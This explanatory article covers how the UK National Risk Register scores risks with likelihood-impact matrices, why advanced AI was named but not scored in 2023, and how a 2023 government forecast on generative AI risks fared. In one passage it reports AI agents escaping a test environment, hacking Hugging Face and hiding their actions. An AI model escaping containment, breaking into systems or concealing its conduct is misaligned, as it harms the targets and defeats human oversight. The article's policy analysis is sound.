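# How national risk registers score advanced AI: likelihood-impact matrices and deep uncertainty

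## How a national risk register scores a risk

A national risk register is a government's published list of the emergencies that could seriously harm a country, with a judgement of how likely each one is and how much damage it would do. Registers usually plot these two judgements on a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood along one axis and impact up the other. Floods, power cuts and pandemics fit the grid fairly well, but advanced AI does not. The UK government has named it as a risk since 2023 without placing it on the grid. That omission may be a fault in the register, or it may fairly reflect how little anyone knows about how AI will develop.

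The UK government assesses the most serious risks to the country in the classified National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA) and publishes a version of it as the National Risk Register (NRR). According to the Emergency Planning College's *UK Resilience Lessons Digest*, the government has made such assessments since 2005 and first published a register in 2008. The *National Risk Register 2023 edition* (2023) was the first to follow the structure and method of the classified document, and it covers 89 risks. The current edition, the *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), came out on 14 July 2026 and has 95 entries.

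Every risk has an owner, normally a government department, which assesses its likelihood and impact. The Department of Health and Social Care, for example, owns the pandemic risk. The Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government, runs the process and challenges the scores. Since the Covid-19 pandemic it has also co-led work on risks that would affect the whole system, though the UK government has said lead departments remain responsible for planning.

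Most users of the result are professionals. England's 38 local resilience forums, which bring together the emergency services and other local responders, draw on the NSRA for their own community risk registers. Companies that run power or water networks and charities that help respond to emergencies use the NRR for continuity planning. Auditors use it too. The National Audit Office began a report on severe space weather with the government's 2025 estimate that it had a 5–25% chance of occurring within five years.

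### From a hazard to a scenario

An earlier edition of the NSRA, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published as evidence, shows how a risk got onto the list. Officials generally needed evidence that the event had at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening in the next year. For an attack, they could rely instead on credible evidence that someone had the intent and capability, and that the UK was vulnerable. A cross-government steering group then asked whether a proposed scenario had consequences that no other entry covered, or was much more likely than the entries it resembled.

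Risks that fell short went onto a list for later review. A risk could be left there because its impact would not stretch central government or because there was not enough evidence to assess it. Readers of the published register therefore cannot tell whether a missing risk is small or could not be assessed.

A pandemic easily meets these criteria, but "pandemic" is too vague to score. The owner has to turn it into a reasonable worst-case scenario, which is the worst plausible form of the risk after excluding highly unlikely variations. Officials use this scenario for planning, not to predict what will probably happen. Scoring every risk this way keeps them from comparing the best case for one risk with the worst case for another.

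The register's entry, the Cabinet Office's *Pandemic*, describes a respiratory disease that half the population catches. Of those who fall ill, 4% need hospital care and 2.5% die. In a country of about 67 million people, that means 33.5 million ill, 1.34 million in hospital and up to 840,000 dead. The emergency stage lasts at least nine months. The scenario is "unmitigated", meaning it excludes the effects of successful government measures and of people changing their behaviour, either of which would lower the numbers.

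Worse pandemics than this are possible. In an older assessment of pandemic influenza, also among the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's papers, officials noted that there was no known link between how easily a flu virus spreads and how severe it is. A virus could therefore be both highly contagious and severe, and cause a pandemic well beyond the reasonable worst case. The scoring deliberately leaves out these extreme cases. Somebody has to judge where to set the cutoff before any scoring begins, and the resulting scores depend on that judgement.

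### Likelihood

The owner next estimates the chance that the scenario will happen at least once within the assessment horizon, the fixed period over which the government judges likelihood. The horizon is two years for malicious risks, such as terrorism and cyber attacks, and five years for all other risks. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) explains that malicious threats can change much more quickly. The government chooses these periods and has used a longer one before. Its *National Security Risk Assessment* factsheet describes an early assessment under the same name that looked 20 years ahead.

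The percentage then becomes a score from 1 to 5.

| Likelihood score | Chance within the horizon | Matching phrase on the probability yardstick |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | below 0.2% | remote chance |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | remote chance |
| 3 | 1–5% | remote chance |
| 4 | 5–25% | highly unlikely |
| 5 | above 25% | anything from "unlikely" to "almost certain" |

The likelihood of a pandemic can be roughly estimated from past ones. Another paper from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry lists four influenza pandemics in a hundred years, in 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009, and puts the annual risk at 3–4%. If each year is independent of the last, the chance of at least one pandemic in five years is 1 − (1 − *p*)⁵, where *p* is the annual chance. That is about 14% if the annual chance is 3%, and 18% if it is 4%. Both fall in the 5–25% band, which has a score of 4, the same as the government's published score for its pandemic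 scenario in 2026.

The match is less reassuring than it looks because the count of four includes every flu pandemic, even mild ones, while the register is supposed to score the chance of one as bad as its scenario. If only the 1918 pandemic was comparable, the annual chance would be about 1% and the five-year chance about 4.9%, which scores 3. So even for one of the best-documented risks on the list, the likelihood score depends on which past events the assessor thinks are relevant.

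Two bodies within the same government can give the same risk different likelihood scores. The UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA), the public health body, uses a similar method and the same five-year horizon in its *Health Security Risk Assessment*. Le Net (2026), in *Pandemic odds top 25% as UKHSA flags respiratory infections as biggest threat*, reported that the agency put the chance of an influenza or coronavirus pandemic above 25%, which would be a 5 on the register's scale. The two bodies may have assessed scenarios of different severity, in which case both scores could be right.

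Attacks have no such record to count, because attackers choose when and how to act. Assessors instead judge the attackers' intent, their capability and the target's vulnerability, then combine the three judgements into one percentage. They use the UK intelligence community's probability yardstick, a table that matches phrases to percentage ranges. Officials call it the PHIA yardstick, after the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment. In the version the government printed in 2023, "unlikely" means 25–35%, "realistic probability" 40–50%, "likely or probable" 55–75%, "highly likely" 80–90% and "almost certain" 95–100%.

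The yardstick's phrases don't match the matrix's columns well. A "highly unlikely" attack falls in the second-highest column, while "remote chance" covers three columns, from near zero up to 5%. Everything in the NSRA is a relatively rare event, so the government put most of the matrix's detail at the low end of the probability range, where the yardstick has the least.

### Impact

The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023) divides impact into seven dimensions: human welfare, behaviour, essential services, the economy, the environment, security and international relations. Most dimensions have several indicators. Those for human welfare include deaths, injuries and the need for shelter, while those for essential services range from transport to banking. Each indicator gets a score from 0 to 5 based on the scope, scale and duration of the harm. The government has published the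 scoring bands for a few indicators, including deaths and economic cost.

| Impact score | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–8 | millions of pounds |
| 2 | 9–40 | tens of millions |
| 3 | 41–200 | hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 201–1,000 | billions |
| 5 | more than 1,000 | tens of billions |

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry has published parts of the classified 2022 assessment, which show the arithmetic for the pandemic and for a smaller risk, an outbreak of an emerging infectious disease. The outbreak scenario has up to 2,000 cases in the UK, a quarter of them fatal, before the authorities bring it under control.

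| Dimension | Pandemic, indicator points | Emerging disease, indicator points | Emerging disease, dimension score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 4 |
| Economy | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 |
| Environment | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 |
| Essential services | 35 of 45 | 17 of 45 | 5 |
| Human welfare | 30 of 35 | 10 of 35 | 4 |
| International order | 10 of 25 | 4 of 25 | 1 |
| Security | 13 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 3 |
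| Total | 103 of 145 | 48 of 145 | |

The pandemic's final impact score is 5 and the smaller outbreak's is 4. The maximum of 145 points, at five points per indicator, implies 29 indicators. A dimension's score seems to follow its worst indicator rather than the average, because the smaller outbreak gets a 5 for essential services with only 17 points out of 45, an average below 2. Its human welfare score fits this reading too, since a quarter of 2,000 cases is 500 deaths, which score 4.

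A spreadsheet tool turns the seven dimension scores into one, but in the published method this step is described only as the scores being "combined to provide a single overall impact score". The overall score cannot be the highest of the seven, because the smaller outbreak has two 5s and an overall score of 4. It cannot be a plain average either, because the pandemic scores 0 for the environment, which limits its average to 4.3, yet its overall score is 5.

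Both axes are logarithmic, meaning that each step multiplies the quantity instead of adding a fixed amount. The upper limits of the likelihood bands rise fivefold at each step (0.2%, 1%, 5%, 25%), as do the limits for deaths (8, 40, 200, 1,000), while the limits for cost rise tenfold. This allows one chart to show both a rail accident and a pandemic. But the impact scale stops at 5, so the pandemic's 840,000 deaths get the same score on that indicator as 1,001 would. If the fivefold steps continued, 840,000 deaths would score 9.

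### Challenge, confidence and the dot on the grid

Panels of outside and government experts then review the owner's figures. Some panels cover a type of risk, such as cyber attacks, and others cover a type of impact across all risks, such as damage to essential services. The impact panels help prevent one department from scoring a week without electricity more harshly than another. Panel members can add evidence, question inconsistent scores and point out where the uncertainty lies. For the 2022 assessment, the government drew on hundreds of experts and about 25,000 pieces of data.

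The likelihood and impact scores also get a confidence rating, which reflects the quality of the evidence, the assumptions in the analysis and outside events that could shift the result. Finally, the risk goes onto the matrix as a dot.

For each risk on that matrix, the government publishes a central score inside a band. The likelihood bands are wide, with 5% and 25% in the same column. Each risk's own page in the NRR also has uncertainty lines, which extend from the plotted dot to show how far the scores might vary. An older pandemic influenza page from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry already marked an upper and a lower range around the scenario.

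Some of the lines are very long. The 2026 register adds an entry for a mass digital outage like the one a faulty CrowdStrike software update caused in July 2024. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*, the likelihood of such an outage runs from 1% to above 25%, and its impact from moderate to catastrophic. These ranges cover three of the five columns and three of the five rows. The format therefore lets officials show when they know little about a risk.

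The main matrix, however, leaves out the lines. It lets readers compare all the risks at once, but a pandemic's position, based on a century of records, looks as certain as that of a digital outage that could fall almost anywhere in the upper right of the grid. The 2023 matrix shows even less about some sensitive risks, because the government plots a group of them at the average of their scores.

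### Acute risks, chronic risks and common consequences

The procedure suits some kinds of risk better than others. An acute risk is a discrete event, such as a major fire or a terrorist attack, that may need an emergency response. A chronic risk is a continuing challenge that erodes the economy, security or way of life, usually over a longer period. Examples include climate change and antimicrobial resistance, in which infections stop responding to drugs.

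The question "how likely is this to happen at least once in five years?" has no useful answer for something already under way. For the earlier NSRA, the government asked owners to write a chronic scenario as an increase or decrease in the risk over a set period. It dropped this approach in the 2022 assessment and removed chronic risks from the process altogether. The two kinds of risk are not fully separate, because a chronic risk can make acute ones more likely or more severe. For example, a pandemic would kill more people if antibiotics no longer worked against the secondary infections.

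Officials defend this selective list by saying that it was never meant to be complete. They plan for common consequences, the effects that many different emergencies share. Fires, bombs and floods can all cause mass casualties, and a hospital system that can cope with mass casualties is useful whatever the cause. On this view, the NSRA needs a representative range of scenarios, and leaving one out does little harm if its effects resemble those of a scenario already included. In the earlier NSRA, the matrix also helped to organise the planning. Risks in the red zone were likely to need their own plans, while generic plans could cover many of the others.

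The argument holds as long as the missing risk resembles something on the list. It also applies more to responding to an emergency than to preventing one, because stockpiles and field hospitals work regardless of the cause, while prevention usually requires knowing it.

### Deep uncertainty

Even when a matrix shows long uncertainty lines, assessors must still estimate a risk's likelihood and impact to place its dot, and it is doubtful that anyone can do this for some risks. In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight drew the classic distinction between "risk", where people can measure the chances, as an insurer can with house fires, and "uncertainty", where they cannot, as with the prospects of an untried business.

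*Deep Uncertainty* (2013), by Warren Walker, Robert Lempert and Jan Kwakkel, describes a broader idea, deep uncertainty, in which experts do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model of how things work, the probabilities, or the value of the outcomes. A government can therefore be deeply uncertain even when every specialist it consults is confident, if their estimates disagree.

In *Don't Know, Can't Know* (2011), David Spiegelhalter and Hauke Riesch divide uncertainty more finely, into five levels, which the pandemic example can illustrate. The first is uncertainty about the event, because even if analysts knew the annual rate exactly, they could not say whether a pandemic will occur in the next five years. The second is uncertainty about a parameter, such as whether the rate is 3% or 4%. The third is uncertainty about the model, such as whether pandemics arrive at random and at a steady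 rate in a world with far more air travel than in 1918. The fourth covers known shortcomings that the model leaves out, such as having only four cases to count, and the fifth covers shortcomings that analysts have not thought of.

The register can record much of this uncertainty. A likelihood band expresses uncertainty about the event, the lines can show a range of rates or the results of rival models if each model produces a number, and a low confidence rating can show that the evidence is thin. None of these can show that experts disagree about which scenario the register should assess. In its 2026 guide, the government describes an era of "radical uncertainty", a phrase from its National Security Strategy, but it means persistent threats from other states, and it still scores cyber attacks and sabotage in the usual bands.

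The path of AI capabilities, meaning which abilities AI systems will gain and how soon, may qualify as deeply uncertain on each part of the Walker definition. There is no agreed model of how growing capability turns into harm, or of how far safeguards will keep up. For the gravest outcomes, there is no series of past cases from which to estimate a rate, as there is for influenza. People also disagree about the value of the outcomes, since the same advance may bring large benefits and new dangers, and the earlier NSRA excluded benefits by design. But the case is not settled, because researchers can measure what current systems do, forecasters put numbers on what comes next, and two or five years is short enough to rule out some possibilities. A department could use those numbers to plot a dot with very long lines around it to show the uncertainty, but the dot's position might then depend mainly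 on which experts the department had asked.

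## The 2023 UK register: AI named but not scored

The matrix in HM Government's *National Risk Register* (2020), published in December, had 38 risks, from wildfires to strikes, and none concerned AI. The register also had no separate summary on AI, although it included one on disinformation for the first time.

Officials did score some slow-moving problems in that edition. They plotted antimicrobial resistance for the first time, along with three entries for serious and organised crime. They described climate change as a long-term trend that would alter other risks, and did not estimate its likelihood or impact.

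The next edition came out in August 2023. AI now had an entry, but as a chronic risk, and the government had just taken all chronic risks off the matrix. That change followed two reviews of the method, neither mainly about AI.

### The Lords committee

The House of Lords set up a committee on risk assessment and risk planning in October 2020. The committee heard 85 witnesses, took evidence on AI as one of several case studies, and read a restricted version of the NSRA. It concluded in *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021) that the NSRA was not rigorous enough to justify the confidence people placed in it.

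One complaint was that the assessment covered only the next two years. Roger Hargreaves, who ran the Cabinet Office unit that produced it, defended the short period, saying it let officials describe a risk in more detail, while a longer one made the risk's direction harder to judge. Sir Patrick Vallance, then the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, told the committee: "If you take a two-year outlook, you get the wrong answer."

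Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, pointed out that some unlikely risks can become likely very quickly. They called this the "velocity" of a risk and wanted assessors to examine it too. The committee agreed that two years was too short for rare and chronic risks, and that assessments of fast-changing ones would soon be out of date.

AI raised both worries because it was changing quickly and its gravest effects might be many years away. One committee member, who had joined hoping to work on extreme risks from new technologies such as AI, told the Lords that people had rarely thought more than two years ahead, according to Parallel Parliament's *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report) Debate* (2023).

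The committee also doubted the likelihood scores, finding that some estimates were uncertain by a factor of ten or more, especially where there were no statistics. On the UK matrix, an estimate of 0.5% to 5% covers two likelihood columns, and one of 0.15% to 1.5% covers three. The committee thought a matrix built on such estimates could give "a false sense of confidence". It also found a bias against risks that were unlikely but very damaging. Piers Millett, a biosecurity specialist, told members that people focus too much on likelihood and forget that some rare events are too harmful to ignore.

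Covid-19 had already shown the danger of relying on one scenario for each risk. The 2017 register included a pandemic influenza scenario with 20,000 to 750,000 deaths, and a scenario for emerging infectious diseases, including new coronaviruses, with up to 100 deaths. By November 2021 a new coronavirus had killed more than 166,000 people in the UK. Three current and former chief scientific advisers told the committee that the government should consider several scenarios for a risk.

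The committee proposed a five-year horizon, with a further 15-year assessment for chronic risks, low-likelihood risks and the most serious ones. It also wanted a second matrix plotting impact against vulnerability, and it wanted officials to group risks using a system devised by the risk researcher Ortwin Renn, which sorts risks partly by how much assessors know about them. Renn's "Pythia" class is for risks whose likelihood and impact are both highly uncertain. The committee's example was human intervention in ecosystems. The committee did not classify AI, but this class would have given officials a way to classify it without first choosing a number.

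### The engineers' review

The Cabinet Office commissioned the Royal Academy of Engineering to review the NSRA method in January 2021. The Academy consulted more than 130 people who worked with the assessment and gave the government 13 recommendations. It published them two years later in *Building resilience*.

Like the committee, the Academy wanted a range of scenarios for each risk. It told officials to question their assumption that a plan for the worst case would also cover milder versions. It found likelihood especially hard to estimate for attacks and for events that had never happened, so it recommended that the government set its priorities mainly by impact and preparedness.

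Its most radical proposal was a matrix that replaced likelihood with preparedness. Assessors would write several scenarios for a risk, estimate the damage in each, and judge how ready the country was to prevent, respond to and recover from it. Risks with high impact and low preparedness would get attention first. The Academy tested this on flooding with officials from the environment department and the Environment Agency, and asked the government to run a pilot.

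This design is attractive for a risk like AI because assessors would not have to estimate the chance of something that has never happened. But they would still have to decide which AI scenarios were plausible enough to prepare for, which is a cruder judgement about likelihood.

The Academy's most important recommendation for AI was that the government concentrate the NSRA on acute risks and assess chronic ones in a "separate but linked process". Chronic risks were awkward to score, and local planners told the Academy that they found the chronic risks in the NSRA confusing.

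The 2020 matrix shows what the Academy meant. It placed the three organised-crime entries below heatwaves, at the second-lowest of five impact levels, where the guide figure for economic damage was £10 million to £100 million. In 2023 the government put the cost of organised crime at £37 billion or more a year. Antimicrobial resistance was at the middle level, where the guide figure was 41 to 200 deaths, but the government later estimated 7,600 UK deaths a year. The guide figures were not strict criteria, and each position combined several kinds of harm. Scoring only the change in a chronic risk, as officials then did, would also leave out most of the harm already occurring. Even so, a reader comparing positions on the matrix would have got a badly wrong idea of which problems were doing the most damage.

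### What the government accepted

The government replied to the Lords in March 2022 with the Cabinet Office's *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks*. By then it also had the Academy's findings.

| Proposal | Government's answer |
|---|---|
| Five-year horizon | Yes where possible, but two years for malicious risks |
| Extra 15-year assessment for some risks | No commitment |
| Several scenarios for each risk | Yes, where this would reduce uncertainty and the impacts and responses would differ |
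| More frequent reassessment | Yes, with continuous updates according to need |
| Matrix of impact against vulnerability | Would consider a stronger focus on vulnerability |
| Renn's classes | Would give them "due consideration" |
| Separate treatment of chronic risks | Yes, with a tailored method |

The Cabinet Office kept the shorter horizon for malicious risks because it judged that uncertainty became "unacceptably high" beyond two years. It could instead have used the longer horizon and published a wider range. The shorter horizon is reasonable for a planner who has to decide what to buy next year, but it means that the register's assessments cover the shortest period for the threats that change fastest, including any deliberate misuse of AI.

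The longer horizon for non-malicious risks changed some scores even where the danger stayed the same. The 2020 matrix showed the chance of each risk in the next year, using the same percentage bands as today. An accident with a 0.4% chance each year would have scored 2. Over five years its chance is about 2%, which scores 3. An attack with the same annual chance has a 0.8% chance over two years, so it still scores 2. Under these rules, an accidental AI failure could score higher than criminal misuse of AI, even if the two were equally likely in any given year.

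The government only partly adopted multiple scenarios. For example, the 2023 matrix has separate entries for coastal, river and surface water flooding, and for national and regional power failures, but it still has only one pandemic scenario.

The government separated chronic risks from the NSRA more fully than it had announced. In March 2022 the Cabinet Office promised to handle them separately "within the NSRA", but the next full assessment, finished that autumn, did not include them. The published register also omitted them, and in August 2023 the government was still setting up the separate process that the Academy had recommended.

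### The AI text

Oliver Dowden, then Deputy Prime Minister, wrote in the register's foreword that technologies such as AI were bringing opportunities "but also a number of risks". This came soon after his mentions of the war in Ukraine, Covid-19 and climate change.

HM Government's *National Risk Register* (2023) discussed AI mainly in its chapter on method, under the heading of chronic risks. It described AI as a risk that the government was examining, with implications "spanning chronic and acute risks". For example, it said AI could increase harmful misinformation and disinformation, or "if handled improperly, reduce economic competitiveness".

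Neither misinformation nor lost competitiveness is an emergency in the register's usual sense. Misinformation is a continuing problem. A false story could set off a riot, but public disorder has its own entry. The point about competitiveness is ambiguous, because a country could lose ground by using AI badly or, out of caution, by using too little of it. The government said that AI posed acute risks but gave no clear example of one.

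A separate box on AI has even less about harm. It mentions faster progress in pharmaceuticals, "a range of potential risks" and uncertainty about AI's "transformative impact". The rest is mostly a list of government policies, including the 2021 AI strategy, a taskforce on foundation models (large general-purpose AI systems), a plan for a central team to monitor AI risks, and the first global summit on AI safety, which the UK was about to host.

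The boxes on the other three chronic risks are much more concrete.

| Chronic risk | Treatment in 2020 | Evidence of harm in the 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | Long-term trend, not scored | UK already 1.2°C warmer than before industrialisation; effects on extreme weather already visible worldwide |
| Antimicrobial resistance | Plotted at the middle impact level | About 7,600 deaths a year in the UK and almost 1.3 million worldwide |
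| Serious and organised crime | Three entries at the second-lowest impact level | At least £37 billion a year in the UK |
| AI | No matrix entry or summary | No figures |

The missing figures do not show that the danger from AI was small, because much of the concern in 2023 was about systems that nobody had built yet, which could have no record of deaths or costs. But AI was unusual in this group because the government had never tried to measure it in the published register, whereas it had measured antimicrobial resistance and organised crime for years before taking them off the grid.

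The other three risks were also covered elsewhere, so readers lost fairly little when the register left them out. Antimicrobial resistance had a five-year national action plan, the National Crime Agency published an annual assessment of organised crime, and climate change had its own Act of Parliament. For AI, the government could point only to a monitoring team that it had promised a few months earlier.

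The government introduced all four boxes as examples of chronic risks "previously found in the NRR". That was true of antimicrobial resistance and organised crime, and loosely true of climate change, but AI had appeared in neither the matrix nor the risk summaries of the 2020 edition. Some press coverage repeated the claim, including *Climate change dropped from government risk register* (Owen, 2023), which reported that AI was one of four risks the government had "dropped". AI actually gained its first entry in the 2023 edition, though without a score.

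Timing may explain why AI appears in the register's text but has no score on the grid. The scores came from the NSRA that officials completed in autumn 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November and public interest in AI surged. In the summer of 2023, officials could write new paragraphs about AI much more easily than they could produce a scenario, have experts challenge it and agree a score. But the Cabinet Office had promised in 2022 to update risks continuously, so timing cannot be the whole reason.

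### Usability and the missing acute risks

The government said it removed chronic risks to make the register as usable as possible for people who prepare for emergencies. Mary Jones, the government's Head of Resilience, similarly wrote in the UK Resilience Lessons Digest's *Learning to Read Risks* (2023) that officials had focused this edition of the register on practitioners with a professional need for the information.

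This is a good argument for the split in general. A local resilience forum can rehearse its response to a flood but can do very little about organised crime as a whole, and the Academy had heard directly that such entries were confusing. The government also responds to chronic risks mainly through policy, which the register is not designed to organise.

Usability is a reason to keep chronic risks off the grid, but it does not explain why AI counts as chronic, and the government's description of AI included acute risks. The Academy had said that chronic risks needed different treatment because of "their slow onset and long timescales". Few people in 2023 would have described AI that way. The Academy separately recommended that the government build up its capacity to identify and assess emerging risks, a category that fits AI better.

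In its *Response to the National Risk Register 2023*, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a UK think tank that works on extreme risks, put AI first among ten areas for improvement. It objected that AI was missing from the acute risks even though the government had acknowledged its acute implications. CLTR gave the examples of accidents, cyber attacks, misinformation and disinformation, all of which AI could make worse. It welcomed the five-year horizon and the planned monitoring team, and asked the government to also assess chronic risks, including extreme ones, over 15 to 25 years.

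The government had a partial answer to this objection. The 2023 register had entries for cyber attacks on electricity, gas, civil nuclear sites, hospitals, transport and telecommunications. If criminals used AI to break into a power company, engineers would still restore the power in the same way, so the plan for the existing scenario would largely work. The departments responsible for those entries could also raise their estimates of what attackers can do as AI improves. On this view, AI changes the scores of other risks and doesn't need its own place on the matrix, which is close to how the government treated climate change in 2020.

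But the government did not set this out. In the 2023 text it explained how climate change and drug resistance could worsen particular acute risks, but not how AI could. A hospital or a power company could not learn from the passages on AI which of the 89 risks AI might affect, or by how much. The answer also does not cover an AI system that acts outside human control, because nothing on the 2023 list closely resembles one. CLTR was therefore right that something was missing, although adding a few sentences to the existing cyber entries would have dealt with much of its complaint.

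Scoring AI as a separate risk would have been much harder, because a department would have needed a scenario and a likelihood, and CLTR offered neither. In the same month, researchers from CLTR and the Alan Turing Institute published a framework for AI risks, *Strengthening Resilience to AI Risk* (Janjeva, Mulani and colleagues, 2023). It sorts the risks by the stage at which they arise, from the design and training of a system to its long-term spread through society. The researchers said explicitly that they were not trying to quantify or compare the risks.

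Janjeva and colleagues also explained why agreement was hard to reach. Most climate scientists agree on which dangers matter most, even if they disagree about what to do, but AI experts in 2023 had no such consensus. Their debate ranged from harms people were already suffering to possible catastrophes in the distant future. A department asked to write one reasonable worst-case scenario for AI would have had to take a side in that debate before it estimated anything.

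The researchers' point about timescales is also a reason not to label AI a chronic risk. If AI risks range from present harms to distant ones, a single entry, whether acute or chronic, will leave some of them out. The 15- to 25-year assessment that CLTR requested would have helped with the distant ones, but fast-moving misuse requires the frequent updates that the Lords committee had recommended for high-velocity risks.

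AI got neither kind of assessment in the public documents of August 2023. The government had removed chronic risks from the register before it had a replacement for the old entries, and it did not publish its analysis of those risks until 2025.

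## The UK science department's own AI risk assessments

Two months after the 2023 register came out, the UK government published a separate assessment of how likely and how harmful the main AI risks were. *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)* accompanied a discussion paper for the first AI Safety Summit and covered generative AI, meaning systems that create text, images, audio or video. It came from the Government Office for Science, then part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). That same autumn, DSIT set up a team to keep an AI risk register. Anyone can now compare the published assessment with what happened, but the government has not released the AI risk register.

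### The assessment to 2025

Officials gave three reasons for looking no further than 2025. AI was advancing quickly, specialists did not agree on how to measure and compare models, and the technology had so many uses that its effects on security were hard to assess. They therefore covered only what they considered the key risks, and they excluded military uses. The Cabinet Office had used similar reasoning when it kept a two-year horizon for malicious risks in the NSRA.

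Because of its short horizon, the assessment left a lot out. The officials thought generative AI might speed up work in biotechnology and quantum computing, but expected most of any added danger from this to come after 2025. The six risks they listed as most significant did not include loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside human control and people cannot easily regain it. A companion annex covered the period to 2030, but only through scenarios.

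The end of the forecast period is also unclear. The officials variously wrote "to 2025", "by 2025" and "over the next 18 months", which from October 2023 runs to April 2025. The period could therefore have ended at the start of 2025, in April or at the end of the year.

The officials expressed many of their judgements in phrases from the probability yardstick, which they printed with the text. They thought open-source models were "highly unlikely" (10–20%) to overtake the best commercial ones by 2025. They used "almost certainly" (95–100%) ten times, mostly for trends already under way in 2023, such as the release of larger language models and the growing ability of unskilled attackers to do damage. The high percentages were reasonable but of little use to a planner, because the open question was how far each trend would go.

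In three of the ten uses, the officials put a 95–100% chance on unanticipated threats or risks emerging. This let them report, as a finding, the kind of uncertainty that Spiegelhalter and Riesch put at their fifth level. A risk matrix can't show such a finding, because each dot on it represents a specific scenario.

The officials also ranked three groups of risk.

| Group | Examples | Likelihood to 2025 | Impact to 2025 |
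|---|---|---|---|
| Digital | Cyber attacks, fraud, impersonation, child sexual abuse images | Highest of the three | Highest of the three |
| Political and social | Manipulation and deception of populations | Increasing | Not given separately |
| Physical | Failures of, or attacks on, infrastructure that uses AI | "Likely" to rise | Not given separately |

The officials did not estimate deaths, costs or the chance of any particular event, so nobody could transfer these groups to the national matrix. The order of the groups is also unclear. The officials put digital risks first up to 2025, but also expected that, as AI spread, political risks would become "as significant", without saying when. Fraud and a loss of public trust do very different kinds of damage, and the officials did not explain how they weighed them. Assessors using the NSRA's impact indicators at least have to show how they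 weigh different kinds of damage.

### How the forecasts turned out

The officials' clearest forecast was that generative AI was "unlikely" (a 25–35% chance) to fully automate computer hacking by 2025. They noted that experiments in using it to find software vulnerabilities and evade detection were much less mature than uses such as tailored phishing.

In *Artificial intelligence update*, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), told MPs about tests by the AI Security Institute, the government body that examines advanced models. The length of the cyber tasks that leading models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and the newest models were well above that trend. At that rate, the length increases more than fivefold in a year, so it matters a good deal whether "by 2025" meant January or December.

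In the summer of 2026, agents running on an OpenAI model escaped from a test environment, hacked into the machine learning company Hugging Face and took steps to hide what they had done, according to Rough's House of Commons Library briefing, *AI safety* (2026). AI was helping defenders too, which the officials had also predicted. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) reports that, by October, two government pilots had helped find and fix more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities in government systems.

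The Hugging Face attack came after the latest date the deadline could mean, so the forecast may well have been right. The officials did not define "fully automate", so it is hard to be sure. An AI agent that breaks into one company without help has automated an attack, but perhaps not hacking as a whole. Either way, a planner who relied on the forecast for even one more year would have been badly unprepared.

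The officials were more confident about fraud and impersonation, judging it "highly likely" (80–90%) that criminals' use of AI would make these crimes more frequent and more sophisticated. Narayan told the Commons in October 2026 that people were using deepfakes to defraud others, and "nudification" tools, which create fake nude images, to humiliate and blackmail them (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). This shows that the danger was real, but the officials had forecast growth, and Narayan gave no figures. Checking the forecast would require crime rates from before and after 2023, and some way of telling how much of any increase was due to AI.

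The passages on synthetic media are even harder to check. The UK held a general election in July 2024, well within the forecast period, but the officials made no predictions about any election. They wrote that synthetic media "could" make up a large proportion of online content by 2026 and that it "risks" eroding public trust in government, but neither word is on the yardstick. They also gave no starting level of trust and did not say how large a fall would count. What they wrote would be consistent with any effect of deepfakes on the election, from changing no votes to deciding the result.

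For weapons, the officials did use the yardstick, judging that dependence on physical supply chains would "almost certainly" remain an impediment to using generative AI for sophisticated physical attacks. They thought that other barriers, such as the need for practical know-how, would persist but were falling, and that AI could speed up the fall. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) cites a speech in October 2026 by Sir Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, who described rogue actors' interest in AI for attack methods and biological weapons. This does not contradict the forecast, because he was describing interest rather than ability. Very little could contradict it, since it would hold even if the impediment shrank a great deal.

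Outsiders also cannot easily tell how much the obstacles have shrunk. The 2025 International AI Safety Report, as quoted in the trade magazine Professional Security, warned that biological and chemical risks are difficult to assess because much of the relevant research is classified.

Some of the remaining judgements are vaguer, such as the statement that the "aggregate risk is significant", which nobody can test. The officials also thought criminals "highly likely" to adopt generative AI at the same pace as the general population. That judgement is precise enough to check in principle, but doing so would require a survey of criminals.

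Some of this vagueness was probably unavoidable, because officials had no agreed model of how AI causes harm, and general statements are easier to defend than specific ones. As a result, they gave their highest probabilities mostly to claims for which a probability added little information, and they gave no probability for the possible damage to democracy.

### The AI Risk Register

The AI Risk Register began with the government's March 2023 white paper on AI regulation, which proposed a central monitoring team. The National Risk Register mentioned the team that August. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience recommended that the team follow established good practice in risk management. DSIT set it up that autumn as the Central AI Risk Function, and the AI Risk Register dates from the same year.

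The government originally intended regulators, departments and outside groups to use the register as "a single source of truth on AI risks". DSIT's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), the response to the white paper consultation, set out this plan and promised a further consultation on the register during 2024.

Soon afterwards, an MP asked how many risks DSIT had identified and how many were on the register. DSIT gave no number but said the white paper had included a commitment to publish the register, and that publication would "commence from Spring 2024".

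A new government took office in July 2024. In September a member of the Commons asked whether ministers planned to introduce an AI risk register, and in December a member of the Lords asked much the same. The register had by then existed for about a year. Feryal Clark, answering the September question for DSIT in *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), said it covered risks to national security, the economy and society. Lord Vallance, the former chief scientific adviser who had criticised the two-year outlook, was now a minister and answered the December question. He said in *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that the government was "considering how best to engage the wider public" on AI risks. Neither minister gave a publication date or mentioned the promised consultation.

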